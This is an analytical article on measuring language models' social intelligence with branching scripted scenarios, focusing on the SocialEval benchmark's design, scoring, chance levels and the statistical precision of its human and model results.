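# Testing the social intelligence of language models with branching scripted scenarios

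## What social intelligence tests measure, and the three main formats

Social intelligence is the ability to understand people and act wisely in dealing with them. Psychologists have tried to measure it in humans since the 1920s. Since about 2019, computer scientists have also tried to measure it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these programs for advice about quarrels and friendships, and researchers use them as stand-ins for people in social experiments, so it matters how well the programs understand what goes on between people. One kind of test places the model in a branching script, a written story whose course depends on the lines the model chooses for the main character. *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of this kind, with 153 stories in Chinese and English. Many of the difficulties with such tests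 long predate language models.

### Social intelligence and the trouble with measuring it

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike established the term "social intelligence" in psychology. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, a magazine article for general readers, Thorndike (1920) distinguished social intelligence from mechanical intelligence, which deals with things, and abstract intelligence, which deals with ideas and symbols. He defined social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", or "to act wisely in human relations". He pointed out that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of it.

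That definition has two parts, understanding people and acting well among them, and later psychologists mostly kept only one. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, a review of the field, found only one later definition that specified both, from 1933. Some psychologists defined social intelligence as getting along with people, and others as judging people's feelings and motives correctly. Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000), in *Social Intelligence*, describe their 1987 proposal, which treats social intelligence as a person's knowledge about the social world. This split matters for testing because a person may understand other people perfectly and still say the wrong thing to them.

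Thorndike doubted that anyone could test social intelligence on paper. He suggested showing a child photographs of women's faces and asking which woman the child would go to for help, but wondered whether pictures could safely replace real people. He wrote that social intelligence "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory". It requires people to respond to, time to adapt the response, and the use of face, voice and gesture.

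The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, a written test from the 1920s, asked people to solve social problems, match a remark to the speaker's state of mind, remember names and faces, answer true-or-false questions about human behaviour and pick the best ending for a joke. According to Weis and Süß, scores correlated as highly as 0.70 with verbal intelligence (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) but did not agree with other measures of social intelligence. A good score may have shown mainly that the person read well. Keating found a similar problem in 1978 with three other written tests. They correlated with one another no more strongly than with tests of academic ability, and they were no better than the academic tests at predicting how well people functioned socially, as judged by their peers.

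Weis and Süß attribute much of the overlap between social and academic test scores to the use of written material. Written language presents a social situation piece by piece and in a highly structured form, unlike real social encounters, so it requires the same abilities as an academic test. Tests of behaviour separated social from academic ability more clearly. In 1983, Ford and Tisak rated people's behaviour in an interview and found that the social measures clustered apart from the academic ones. A year later, Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward had people play a doctor interviewing a patient. Few of the interview scores correlated closely with academic ability, and some correlated negatively.

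In 1995, Wong and colleagues measured both halves of Thorndike's definition in one study. They tested how well people read others and had raters judge how those people handled a first meeting with someone of the opposite sex. Skill at reading people correlated 0.67 with academic intelligence but only 0.54 with skill at handling the meeting. So even a sound test of how well people understand others may be a poor substitute for testing how they act.

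Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, pooled 87 studies and found that abilities concerned with people (social, emotional and what they call personal intelligence) are distinct from abilities such as working with numbers or shapes. This suggests that Lee Cronbach, a leading authority on psychological testing who by the 1960s had called attempts to measure social intelligence fruitless, was too harsh. Still, Bryan and Mayer had expected social intelligence to be the hardest of the three to distinguish, given its poor record in earlier research.

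Social intelligence is harder to score than arithmetic, where each question has a right answer. Wild, Cutler and Bachorowski (2023) point out in *Quantifying social performance* that social interactions are seldom plainly correct or incorrect. Without an agreed standard for success, it is hard to show that any test measures what it is meant to measure.

Tests of language models share both problems. Most of them use text, which made the human tests hard to distinguish from reading tests and is also what language models handle best. The correlations found in people cannot establish whether verbal and social scores also overlap among models.

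### Situational judgment tests

The situational judgment test has served psychologists better than most written formats. It describes a situation, usually at work, lists several possible responses and asks the test-taker which is best, or which they would choose. Reddock (2017), in *Development and Test of a Theory of Applicant Reactions*, traces the format back to the George Washington test, which had a part called Judgment in Social Situations. In his own example, an employee who used to be reliable, and who can be sensitive to criticism, has begun to hand in late and careless work. The manager's possible responses are to have an informal word, call Human Resources, wait and see, or request a formal meeting. Test makers decide how much credit each answer earns, typically from experts' ratings or from the answers that good performers give.

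Employers like these tests because they help predict job performance. Reddock cites an average correlation of 0.20, which is modest but useful when a firm has many applicants. The same research found a correlation of 0.32 with general cognitive ability, so the tests still overlap with it, though less than the older ones did. Lievens and Sackett (2012), in *The Validity of Interpersonal Skills Assessment Via Situational Judgment Tests*, followed 723 medical students who had taken a video version at admission. The scores predicted their performance as interns seven years later and in their jobs nine years later. In their account, the test measured whether applicants knew how to behave towards people, without requiring them to do it.

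Branching tests for people appeared more than twenty-five years before SocialEval. Olson-Buchanan, Drasgow and colleagues (1998), in *Interactive video assessment of conflict resolution skills*, gave one to 347 supervisors. As Reddock describes it, the test showed nine filmed workplace conflicts with four possible responses to each, and the supervisor's choice determined the next scene. Scores correlated with managers' ratings of how the supervisors handled conflict on the job (r = 0.26) but were unrelated to two measures of cognitive ability. The second result is striking given the history of the written tests, but it may be due as much to the video as to the branching, and the study does not separate their effects.

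Research on branching remained scarce. By 2017, Reddock had found only three peer-reviewed articles on it, two of them about how test-takers reacted to the format. *A theory of branched situational judgment tests and their applicant reactions* (Reddock, Auer and Landers, 2020) still reported very little empirical work, although employers were increasingly using such tests. Psychology therefore offers a precedent for branching, but hardly any evidence that a branched test measures people better than the same questions in a fixed order.

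In a branching test, if each of four responses leads to its own scene, three choices in a row require 64 scenes at the last step alone, which is why some designers let the branches merge again. In Reddock's experiment, branching raised people's motivation but made the test seem less fair to them, because not everyone gets the same questions.

### One situation in three formats

Researchers test language models in three main formats, and one invented situation can show how the formats differ. Joan lent her van to her brother-in-law Victor for a weekend. Three weeks later he still has it, and she needs it on Saturday for a market stall. Victor hasn't heard about the stall, and Joan's husband told him she wouldn't need the van before spring.

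A **static test** consists of separate questions, and no answer changes what comes next. The model reads the paragraph above and then a question, such as why Victor has not offered to bring the van back. It picks one of several written answers, which is scored against a fixed answer key. This question calls for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want, feel or intend. The correct answer is that Victor thinks Joan does not need the van. A model that assumes Victor knows what it has read about the market stall will instead answer that he is being selfish.

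Chen and colleagues note that one family of tests for models is inspired by clinical tests of theory of mind in people, while another checks everyday knowledge of how people behave. Both test the understanding half of Thorndike's definition. A model could know exactly what Victor believes and still handle the telephone call badly. A situational judgment test, which would ask what Joan should do, comes closer to testing action, but it is still static because the next question will be about somebody else whatever the model answers.

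In a **branching script**, the model plays Joan. It reads who she is, what she wants and the dialogue so far, in which she has rung Victor and he has talked cheerfully about all the furniture he still has to move. It must then choose between two candidate utterances, which are prewritten lines for the main character. Joan can tell Victor to keep the van as long as he likes, or she can mention the stall and ask to collect the van on Friday. The first line leads to a scene on Friday night in which she begs her sister to step in, and the second leads to one in which Victor admits he has dented the door. Each scene is an episode, the point where a chosen line moves the story to the next episode is a transition, and a complete route from the opening to an ending is a plot line.

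The writers decide in advance which endings count as Joan getting her van, so nobody has to grade the model's performance afterwards. This avoids the problem Wild and colleagues describe, because success means reaching one stated goal. However, the score leaves out an ending's other effects on the family. The writers can also score the model on separate questions about the lines themselves, such as which of several shows persuasive skill. The fairness complaint from the human tests applies here too. A model that chooses the generous line is never told about the dented door, so two models may be scored on partly different stories.

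In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who studied how people and computers understand stories, used the word "script" for a familiar sequence of social events that people keep in memory. In their best-known example, a customer sits down in a restaurant, orders, eats, pays and leaves, and anyone hearing the story fills in the steps the teller skips. Chen and colleagues draw on this idea to argue for testing models in connected scenes, because each step in a social activity prepares for the next. Their stories follow a much looser sequence than a restaurant visit, though, because the main character can change the course of the plot at every transition.

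An **open-ended simulation** has no prewritten lines or ending. The model is again told who Joan is and what she wants, but it writes her lines itself, and a second model or a person replies as Victor. The model might offer to help Victor move his furniture on Sunday, or it might invent a buyer for the van to scare him into returning it. Often a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output, then reads the conversation and decides how well Joan did. Sometimes a panel of people does this instead. The decision can be hard if, for example, Victor says only that he will try to drop the van off on Friday. Of the three formats, this comes closest to what Thorndike asked for, because it includes a partner who responds and time to adapt, though a text exchange still lacks the face and the voice.

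Chen and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, built SocialEval to address two problems they saw in tests where models role-play towards a goal. They argue that these tests keep to a single episode, so they miss how a choice in one scene shapes the choices open in later ones. They also argue that the tests score only the final outcome, so a failure gives little hint of where the conversation went wrong. SocialEval's scripts therefore average 6.5 connected episodes and come with 2,493 multiple-choice questions about 32 interpersonal abilities. The team tested models released between 2023 and early 2025. The first criticism seems the stronger, even allowing for a difference in vocabulary. In SOTOPIA, a well-known open-ended simulation from 2023, an "episode" is a whole conversation, while in SocialEval it is one scene of a longer story. The second criticism is too sweeping,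 because SOTOPIA also rates things like the conversation's effect on the relationship, though only after the conversation ends.

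## How a branching script is built

Chen and colleagues hired screenwriters to write SocialEval's 153 scripts by hand. They call each script a "world tree", made up of characters, an opening scenario, episodes, transitions and endings. In the script they use to introduce the method, the main character is Ming Qin, a boy trying to get away from school bullies.

### From characters to endings

A SocialEval script has about six characters, and the writers fix all of the supporting characters' lines in advance. Each character has a public profile that the others know, covering details such as identity, past and relationships. Each also has a private profile and a social goal, both hidden from the others. In one script, the main character, Ming Qin, has just started middle school, and his goal is to escape bullying safely. The supporting characters are three bullies, a teacher, Ming Qin's father,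 a gang member and a police officer.

The model reads Ming Qin's profiles and goal, and information about the other characters. Secrets matter less here than in a live conversation, where whoever played the teacher would have to respond without knowing what Ming Qin wants. In a script, the writers know everyone's goals and have already written every reply.

Every plot line starts from the opening scenario. One day after school, the three bullies drag Ming Qin into a restroom, corner him in a stall and threaten to take his money. The story then continues in episodes of dialogue, which may move to a new place or topic or a changed relationship. A script contains about 101 exchanges, or roughly 16 per episode. The writers also supply the main character's lines within the episodes, so the model speaks for Ming Qin only at the transitions.

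At the first transition, Ming Qin can hand over all his money and beg the bullies to let him go, or he can tell them calmly that he is calling a teacher and will not back down. If he begs, he gets away for the moment and the story continues. If he stands up to them, they feel humiliated, beat him and take the money anyway. Each candidate utterance expresses at least one of the 32 abilities. The writers labelled begging as persuasive skill and the calm refusal as confidence regulation. Later choices let Ming Qin turn to a teacher he trusts, ask his father to help him get away, or gather friends for revenge.

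The writers mark each ending as a success or a failure, which can require judgement. In one of Ming Qin's endings the police stop the bullying, in another he responds to violence with violence, and in a third he gives up a lot to move away. In the third he escapes his bullies, but perhaps not in the intended way. Scripts have 1.41 successful endings on average, so most have only one.

In mathematical terms, Chen and colleagues treat a script as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of step-by-step choices, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. The state s is the current episode, the action a is the chosen line, and a function F gives the next episode:

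s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t))

A second function returns 1 if the character has reached the goal and 0 if not. Nothing in the script is random, so the same choices always lead to the same ending. How the character reached an episode doesn't affect what follows, so two routes can lead to the same episode, as long as it makes sense after both.

### Nine combinations, seven kinds of story

Each script also has a social orientation, which is the balance between the main character's interests and those of others. Chen and colleagues define it with two scales, self-interest and altruism, that each take the values 1, 0 and -1, giving nine possible pairs. On the self-interest scale, 1 means strongly pursuing one's own gain and -1 means sacrificing one's own interests. On the altruism scale, 1 means putting others' interests first and -1 means neglecting them. On both scales, 0 means balancing one's own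 interests with those of others. The invented examples below use Joan, Victor and the van again.

| Self-interest | Altruism | Orientation | Group | Scripts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Cooperation | Prosocial | 25 | Joan and Victor plan one trip that carries both her stock and his furniture. |
| 1 | 0 | Negotiation | Prosocial | 29 | Joan bargains for the van on Saturday by offering it to Victor on Sunday. |
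| 0 | 1 | Assistance | Prosocial | 26 | Joan spends a free evening helping Victor carry wardrobes. |
| -1 | 1 | Altruism | Prosocial | 26 | Joan gives up her stall so that Victor can finish moving. |
| 1 | -1 | Competition | Proself | 27 | Joan takes the van back with her spare key and leaves Victor stranded. |
| 0 | -1 | Induction | Antisocial | 10 | Joan talks Victor into an overpriced rental, from which she gains nothing. |
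| -1 | -1 | Conflict | Antisocial | 10 | Joan wrecks the van in a rage, so that neither of them can use it. |
| 0 | 0 | Chitchat | Dropped | None | Joan and Victor talk about the weather. |
| -1 | 0 | Withdrawal | Dropped | None | Joan cancels her stall to avoid an awkward call, which does Victor no good. |

Chen and colleagues dropped chitchat because it has no clear social goal, and withdrawal because it is rare. However, the caption of their table of orientations lists the pair excluded as rare as (0, -1), which is induction, even though induction appears in the table and has ten scripts. The caption is almost certainly a mistake, which remains in the version published at the ACL conference in 2025.

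The scheme resembles one that psychologists have used for decades to study social value orientation, meaning how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock devised a simple way to measure it. A person might choose between $100 for themselves with $10 for a stranger, and $85 for each of them. The stranger has no say, so the choice depends only on what the person wants and not on guesses about what the stranger will do. In 1973 Griesinger and Livingston represented such preferences as directions on a circle. If a person tries to maximise

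a × (own outcome) + b × (other's outcome),

then the pair (a, b) gives the direction. Leaving out (0, 0), SocialEval's pairs correspond to eight evenly spaced directions on this circle.

The two schemes label some of these directions differently, most importantly for negotiation. On the circle, (1, 0) is the individualist, who cares about their own outcome and is indifferent to the other person's. Psychologists group individualists with competitors as "proself". Chen and colleagues count (1, 0) as prosocial, even though they define negotiation as putting one's own interests first and bargaining for the best possible result. They could reply that a 0 on their altruism scale means balancing interests, not indifference, and people who bargain usually leave the other side with something. But moving negotiation to the proself group would give SocialEval 77 prosocial and 56 proself scripts instead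 of 106 and 27, so any comparison between the two groups depends partly on how negotiation is classified.

The negative values also differ. A negative weight on the circle means that a person wants the outcome to be worse, which is uncommon when the outcome is their own. In SocialEval, a -1 for self-interest means only that the character accepts a loss, as Joan does when she gives up her stall without wanting to lose the money. SocialEval's two scales also overlap, since both define 0 as balancing one's own interests with other people's. Taken literally, these definitions mean that a character in an assistance script both balances the two and puts others first. The seven labels work well enough for sorting stories, but the numbers assigned to them are not measurements.

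Researchers infer a person's social value orientation from that person's choices, whereas SocialEval's writers assign an orientation to each story before any model plays it. A model that does badly in competition scripts has trouble with stories about competition, but finding out whether it prefers to cooperate requires a separate look at its choices.

### How many choices a model makes

The average script has 6.5 episodes, 5.5 transitions, 2.17 candidate utterances per transition and 9.46 plot lines. Chen and colleagues do not report how many choices a model makes on its way through a story, but an estimate from their averages is about three, which is fewer than the number of transitions.

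If each choice offers 2.17 lines, then k choices in a row create 2.17^k different routes. Five and a half choices would create about 71 plot lines, far more than the 9.46 that the scripts have. Solving 2.17^k = 9.46 gives

k = log(9.46) / log(2.17) ≈ 2.9.

The 6.5 episodes must therefore be the total across all the branches, and one playthrough visits only some of them. A second calculation supports this. When branches never rejoin, each choice among 2.17 lines adds 1.17 plot lines. If all 6.5 episodes ended in such a choice, a script would have 1 + 6.5 × 1.17 = 8.6 plot lines, which is close to the reported figure.

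The estimate is rough, because it combines averages and assumes that all routes are equally long. Where some routes end early, a player choosing at random would make slightly fewer choices on average. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Weighted by the number of scripts, the averages for the seven orientations come to about 10.5 plot lines, not 9.46, but using 10.5 raises the estimate only to 3.0.

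Altruism scripts are the exception, averaging 16.13 plot lines, which implies about four choices per playthrough. With 7.18 episodes and 2.01 lines per choice, a script could have only about eight plot lines if its branches never rejoined. Different routes through these scripts must therefore share episodes, so the "world tree" is not strictly a tree here. Chen and colleagues also describe the plot lines as intertwining.

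One run through all 153 scripts involves roughly 450 choices, or about three per script, with about 16 exchanges to read for each choice. Three choices are enough for an early one to rule out a good ending, but the sequence is short for a test built around connected scenes.

### Writing and checking the scripts

The writers modelled their scenarios on interactive videos from YouTube and the Chinese site BiliBili. They found too few videos for the induction and conflict orientations, in which characters harm others. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason for writing only ten scripts of each. These scripts are also smaller than the rest, with about four characters and 69 exchanges, compared with six and 109 in the prosocial ones. Differences between the groups may therefore reflect the length and complexity of the stories as well as their orientation.

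The choice of models may also explain the subject matter. Chen and colleagues print extracts from 28 stories, five of which involve zombies. Others concern palace intrigue, spies, a plane crash and a mission to another planet, and some rework familiar films. Such plots can still contain ordinary social problems. In one zombie story, the main character has to decide whether to join a dormitory mate whose invitation the others have turned down. But the claim that the episodes "closely mirror real-world social dynamics" is hard to accept for the set as a whole, because people learn how to ask a teacher for help from experience but can only know from fiction how to lead survivors through an outbreak.

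Inspectors then checked that the characters and setting fitted the intended orientation, the plot was coherent, the ability labels and questions were accurate, and the distractors (the wrong answers to the ability questions) were hard to spot. Every inspector first practised on two scripts and received feedback. Chen and colleagues assigned inspectors to scripts at random. One inspector corrected the script, and a second compared the corrected version with the original, inspected it again and discussed any differences with the first. If they still disagreed, a third helped them settle the final changes. A third inspector also reviewed the scripts that had passed the first two.

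The average agreement rate was 95%. This suggests that the scripts contain few errors such as self-contradictory plots, but it is weaker evidence that the writers were right about how people behave. The second inspector saw the first one's corrections and discussed them with the first, so the two judgements were not independent. Chen and colleagues also do not explain what counted as one agreement or give separate rates for the four checks. Readers therefore cannot tell how often inspectors disputed whether a line would lead to its scripted result, the judgement that matters most for the goal achievement score.

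Each script took about 12 hours and cost about $40, or roughly 1,800 hours and $6,100 for all 153. The whole project, including quality control, took four months. If the $40 paid for all 12 hours, the rate was a little over $3 an hour. The people who built, checked and took the test were mainly college students, so the "screenwriters" may not have been professionals. Chen and colleagues attribute SocialEval's small size to the difficulty and cost of writing scripts by hand. Difficulty is the more plausible reason, since at these rates another 153 scripts would cost only about $6,100.

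### Other ways to build such a test

Writing a script by hand gives the test's makers control over every consequence, but they could instead use an existing branching story. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) uses *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game with 32 chapters in which the player's decisions change the plot. The game keeps scores for how characters feel about one another and determines which events follow each decision. These records supply the correct answers, so the test depends less on human annotators, but it relies on one game's writers to decide how everybody behaves. The models answer multiple-choice questions about video clips from the game rather than playing it.

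A test built from real conversations would not depend on a writer's idea of how people talk. *SI-Bench* (2025) uses dialogues between real people, and its annotators assessed eight models' replies in 312 of them. These dialogues are more authentic than any script, but they cannot branch, because each took only one course and nobody knows what the other person would have said to a different reply. A branching test needs those replies, so a person or a program has to invent them.

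Test makers also have to choose between a few deep scripts and many shallow ones. SocialEval's 153 scripts contain almost a thousand episodes, each of which could have been a separate scene with one choice. *AgentSense* (2025) has 1,225 scenarios built from existing scripts. More scenarios make the scores steadier. SocialEval has only ten induction scripts, so a different ending in one of them moves a model's score for that orientation by ten percentage points. Deeper scripts also take more writing, because one more choice per playthrough would raise SocialEval's average number of plot lines from about 9.5 to more than 20 unless the writers merged some of them.

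Deep scripts are worth this trade-off if the connections between scenes reveal something that separate scenes would not. This is plausible, since a line that calms a quarrel now may concede something the character needs later. Chen and colleagues did not test it, though they could have presented the same transitions to the same models as unrelated questions, with a short summary of the story so far, and compared the results. Until someone runs that comparison, many short scripts seem better for ranking models, and SocialEval's longer ones for studying where a particular story goes wrong.

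The supporting characters can be fixed, as in SocialEval, or improvised. In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), both sides improvise. In one scenario, two friends are camping on a cold night with one blanket. One friend's goal is to keep it, and the other's is to get a share. The second friend can offer a reason that no scriptwriter thought of, and the first can respond to it. But two models tested on this scenario may face quite different opponents, one stubborn and one generous. *NICE* (2026), another test of social intelligence, describes open-ended scenarios as trading control for ecological validity, or resemblance to real life.

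Test makers can recover some of that control. The training method in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) compares several possible lines at the same point in a conversation. Each line receives one new reply from the same partner model, with the same settings and the same recorded seed, a number that makes the model's random choices repeatable. In effect, a model writes a branching script one step deep during the conversation. The paper acknowledges that the seed does not remove the uncertainty about how the partner might respond. A line can still be judged better because the partner happened to give a friendly reply.

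Fixed characters remove that element of luck and let every model take exactly the same test. But they also turn the writers' guess about how people would react into a certainty. Whenever Ming Qin threatens to call a teacher, the bullies beat him. Some real bullies would do the same, but others would back off, and some would return the next day if he handed over his money. A model that chooses the threat may have misjudged the situation, or it may only have disagreed with the writers about what kind of bullies these were.

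## Scoring by outcome: does the character reach the goal?

SocialEval's goal achievement score is the percentage of scripts in which a model reaches an ending that the writers marked as meeting the main character's goal. The score can be hard to interpret because each result depends on about three choices in a row and there are only 153 scripts.

### From the prompt to a pass or a fail

At every transition, Chen and colleagues give the model a new prompt that tells it to act as the main character. The prompt then provides the character's public profile, private profile and goal, information about the other characters, the dialogue so far and the candidate lines. The model must pick the line "most likely to achieve" the goal. It has to write its explanation before the letter of the chosen line, so it reasons before choosing. The Chinese prompt instead asks for the line most likely to reach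 the target ending, which reveals that the story has fixed endings.

Because the instructions tell the model to pursue the goal, it doesn't have to work out whether it should win, keep the peace or stay true to a personality. A failure therefore means that it either misjudged where a line would lead or followed some habit against its instructions. The model cannot see later episodes or take back a line.

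Language models sometimes favour an option because of its position in the list. To counter this, Chen and colleagues shuffle the lines three times, ask the model each time and take the majority answer. There is always a majority when the model chooses between two lines, but with three it can give a different answer each time, and they do not explain how they break such a tie.

The vote turns a bias towards one position into noise, but does not remove it. A model that always picked the first option would end up with whichever line happened to come first at least twice, which is a coin toss. For a model that does weigh the lines, the vote helps. If it picks the right line 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, at least two of its three answers will be right 90% of the time:

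0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The real gain must be smaller, because a model that misreads a scene will probably misread it in any order. Still, the vote gives the model a small advantage over the people in the comparison group, for whom Chen and colleagues describe no such vote.

The Markov decision process behind each script is goal-conditioned, meaning that its reward of 1 or 0 depends on the character's stated goal. If r(i) is the reward at the end of script i, the score over N scripts is

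G = 100 × (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(N)) / N.

This formula gives no credit for partial progress. A model scores 0 whether it goes wrong at the first transition or the last.

### How small errors compound

To see how the choices combine, suppose the story of Joan and her van has three transitions with two lines to choose from at each, and a wrong line ends the story at once.

| Transition | Line that fails | Line that keeps the goal in reach |
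|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joan tells Victor to keep the van as long as he likes. | Joan mentions the stall, and Victor admits that he has dented the door. |
| 2 | Joan shouts at him about the door, and he hangs up. | Joan leaves the door for later, and Victor explains that he has one more sofa to move on Saturday. |
| 3 | Joan orders him to cancel the sofa, and on Friday he doesn't answer the bell. | Joan offers to move the sofa with him on Friday evening, and she drives the van home. |

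The story has four endings, one of them successful. A player who picked an ending at random would succeed 25% of the time. But a player who tossed a coin at each transition would need three correct choices to succeed, which would happen only ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% of the time. Half of these players would fail at the first transition.

The difference comes from the shape of the tree. If all four endings came after exactly two choices, both methods would give 25%. If the one successful ending came straight after the first choice, a player choosing by coin toss would reach it half the time. The number of endings is therefore only a rough guide to how often a player would succeed by chance.

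Compounding also affects players who choose well. If a player picks the right line with probability p at each choice and needs k right choices, the chance of success is p^k. With three choices, a player who is right 80% of the time succeeds 51% of the time, and one who is right 85% of the time succeeds 61% of the time, so a five-point difference in accuracy produces a ten-point difference in the final score.

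The same formula can be used to estimate accuracy per choice from a score. SocialEval's averages imply about three choices per playthrough, so the cube root of the score gives a rough estimate. This assumes that every choice has one right line and that no later choice can repair a mistake. Neither assumption holds for every script, since some have more than one successful ending, but the estimate is good enough for comparing players.

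### What people and models scored

Chen and colleagues tested 19 models in their main experiment and nine more in an appendix. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, came first in both languages, just ahead of OpenAI's o1. The last column of the table below gives the cube-root estimate.

| Player | Goal achievement score, Chinese (%) | Goal achievement score, English (%) | Implied accuracy per choice, Chinese / English (%) |
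|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 61.84 | 55.16 | 85 / 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.11 | 45.68 | 78 / 77 |
| o1 | 47.04 | 45.43 | 78 / 77 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.96 | 45.23 | 78 / 77 |
| GPT-4o | 44.62 | 42.69 | 76 / 75 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 40.34 | 37.10 | 74 / 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.81 | 28.20 | 68 / 66 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 29.47 | 27.26 | 67 / 65 |

All 28 models scored below the average person. Chen and colleagues report the smallest gap as "23.8%/17.2%" for Chinese and English, but these figures are relative to the human score. In Chinese, the best model scored 47.11, which is 23.8% lower than the human score of 61.84. In percentage points, the gaps are 14.7 for Chinese and 9.5 for English.

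The gap is even smaller when measured per choice. In Chinese, people chose the line that kept the goal in reach about 85% of the time, and the best models did so about 78% of the time. The same difference per choice would produce a different gap in the final score over a longer story, so the models' 15-point deficit is specific to stories of this length and isn't a general measure of social skill.

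These scores cover models from 2023 to early 2025. No SocialEval score seems to have been published for a model released in 2026. Researchers who train models for social skill have turned to other tests. *SocialRL* (2026) also reports *Goal Achievement*, but a judge model scores it after open-ended conversations, so the percentages are not comparable with SocialEval's. *ZenGen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averages 78.44% over five tests of social reasoning, but SocialEval is not among them, and *Social-R1* (2026) doesn't use SocialEval either. Newer models may well have closed the gap with people on SocialEval, but nobody can tell without testing them on it.

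### How well would a random player do?

A score of 30% would be respectable if guessing gave 10%, but not if it gave 25%. Chen and colleagues give no chance level in their main tables, but their description of the scripts allows an estimate. The average script has 1.41 successful endings and 9.46 plot lines, so a player who landed on a plot line at random would succeed about 15% of the time. Across the seven orientations, the estimate ranges from 8% for altruism stories to 17% for competition stories.

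By this standard even the weakest models did better than chance overall, scoring roughly twice as much as a random player. In some kinds of story they did not. Induction scripts, in which the main character leads somebody else into a loss, have 1.10 successful endings and 8.00 plot lines on average, for a chance level of about 14%. Several of the small models were at that level or under it:

| Model | Induction, Chinese (%) | Induction, English (%) |
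|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.07 | 10.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.49 | 8.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.42 | 9.41 |
| GLM-4-9B | 15.74 | 9.22 |
| *Random player (estimate)* | *14* | *14* |

Compared with chance, the induction scores of small models provide almost no evidence of skill. Their English scores of 9% to 10% are below the 14% expected from guessing, but ten scripts are too few to establish that they did worse than chance. A model can fall below chance if it consistently prefers lines that lead away from the goal, which is a real possibility in stories about deceiving people. Claude 3 Opus scored 27.46% and 25.31% on the same scripts, about twice the chance level, while people averaged 65% and 60%.

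The estimate treats all plot lines as equally likely, but a random player reaches the short ones more often, as Joan's story illustrates. If the writers tended to put failures early and successes late, the true chance level is lower than 15%. Anyone could calculate the exact chance level for each script, because Chen and colleagues have published all 153 scripts and the scoring program. This would involve giving each line at a transition the same probability, following every route and adding up the probabilities of the successful endings. The exact chance level should be reported next to the scores.

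### How precise are the scores?

A different set of 153 stories would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates by how much. For a test with n independent passes or fails and a success rate p, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

DeepSeek-R1 scored 47% in Chinese on 153 stories, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. A common rule of thumb allows two standard errors in each direction, so the result is compatible with a score of 39% to 55% on a larger collection of similar stories.

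The standard error for people's scores is less certain. Chen and colleagues hired 20 graduate students, each of whom played 14 scripts in each language. If those 280 attempts per language were independent, the standard error would be about 3 points. But Chen and colleagues do not say whether everyone played the same 14 scripts. If they did, and if each script was either easy for everyone or hard for everyone, the 280 attempts would carry no more information than 14, and the standard error would be 13 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between 3 and 13 points.

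On the favourable assumption, the human lead of 14.7 points in Chinese is about three times the combined standard error of 5 points, so it would be hard to attribute to chance. The lead of 9.5 points in English is a little under twice the combined error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. On the unfavourable assumption, neither lead means much. The fact that all 28 models scored below the human average does not strengthen the evidence, because they were all compared with the same human baseline. If the people had played an unusually easy set of scripts, every model would have fallen behind. Chen and colleagues could resolve much of this uncertainty by reporting the models' scores on the scripts that people played.

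The human scores for the separate orientations are all multiples of 2.5%, such as 70%, 55% and 37.5%, as they would be with 40 attempts per orientation. So each person probably played two scripts of each kind. The overall human score depends on how the orientations are weighted. A plain average of the seven would be 59.6% in Chinese and 54.3% in English, slightly lower than the published figures, which are closer to an average weighted by the number of scripts in the full set.

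Two scripts per person also explain the strangest line in the results, the "best human" who scores 100% in every orientation and in both languages. Chen and colleagues took the best human result for each task. In the Chinese conflict stories, the average person succeeded only 37.5% of the time. Somebody with that success rate would get two out of two with a probability of 0.375², or 14%. Among 20 such people, the chance that at least one manages it is

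1 − (1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 95%.

A perfect score was therefore close to guaranteed even where people did worst. At the average success rate in Chinese, a single person would get all 14 scripts right only about once in 800 tries, so the overall figure of 100% probably combines the best results of several people. It doesn't show that a socially gifted person would reach 100%, or prove that every script is solvable.

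Most of the score differences among the leading models are also too small to support a ranking. One script is worth 0.65 points, and DeepSeek-R1 leads o1 by 0.07 points in Chinese and 0.25 in English, less than half a script. The scores support the claim that the best open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, had caught up with closed ones, but not Chen and colleagues' stronger conclusion that open-source models "have slightly surpassed" them.

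Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate standard errors suggest, because both are tested on the same scripts and only the scripts where their results differ affect the gap between their scores. If their results differed on 30% of the scripts, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.4 points, and a convincing lead would need to be around 9 points. The top nine models in the Chinese results, from DeepSeek-R1 down to Claude 3 Sonnet, are within 4 points of one another, so their order could easily change with new scripts. DeepSeek-R1's lead over the small open models, which have seven to nine billion parameters, is 13 to 19 points, large enough to be convincing.

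The effect of size within a model family is probably real too. In Chinese, the four Qwen-2.5 models scored 33.89%, 37.18%, 38.83% and 40.34%, from smallest to largest. None of these steps would be convincing alone, but larger models scored higher in all five families that Chen and colleagues tested at several sizes, in both languages.

All these error estimates are rough, and those from small tests need extra caution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula tends to give error bars that are much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many observations. SocialEval's full set is small enough for this warning to apply, and it has only ten induction scripts. For a model that succeeds in two of the ten, the usual formula gives a range of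 −5% to 45%, although no score can be negative. Wilson's method, an older alternative for small samples, gives 6% to 51%. Nearly every model's induction score falls within that range.

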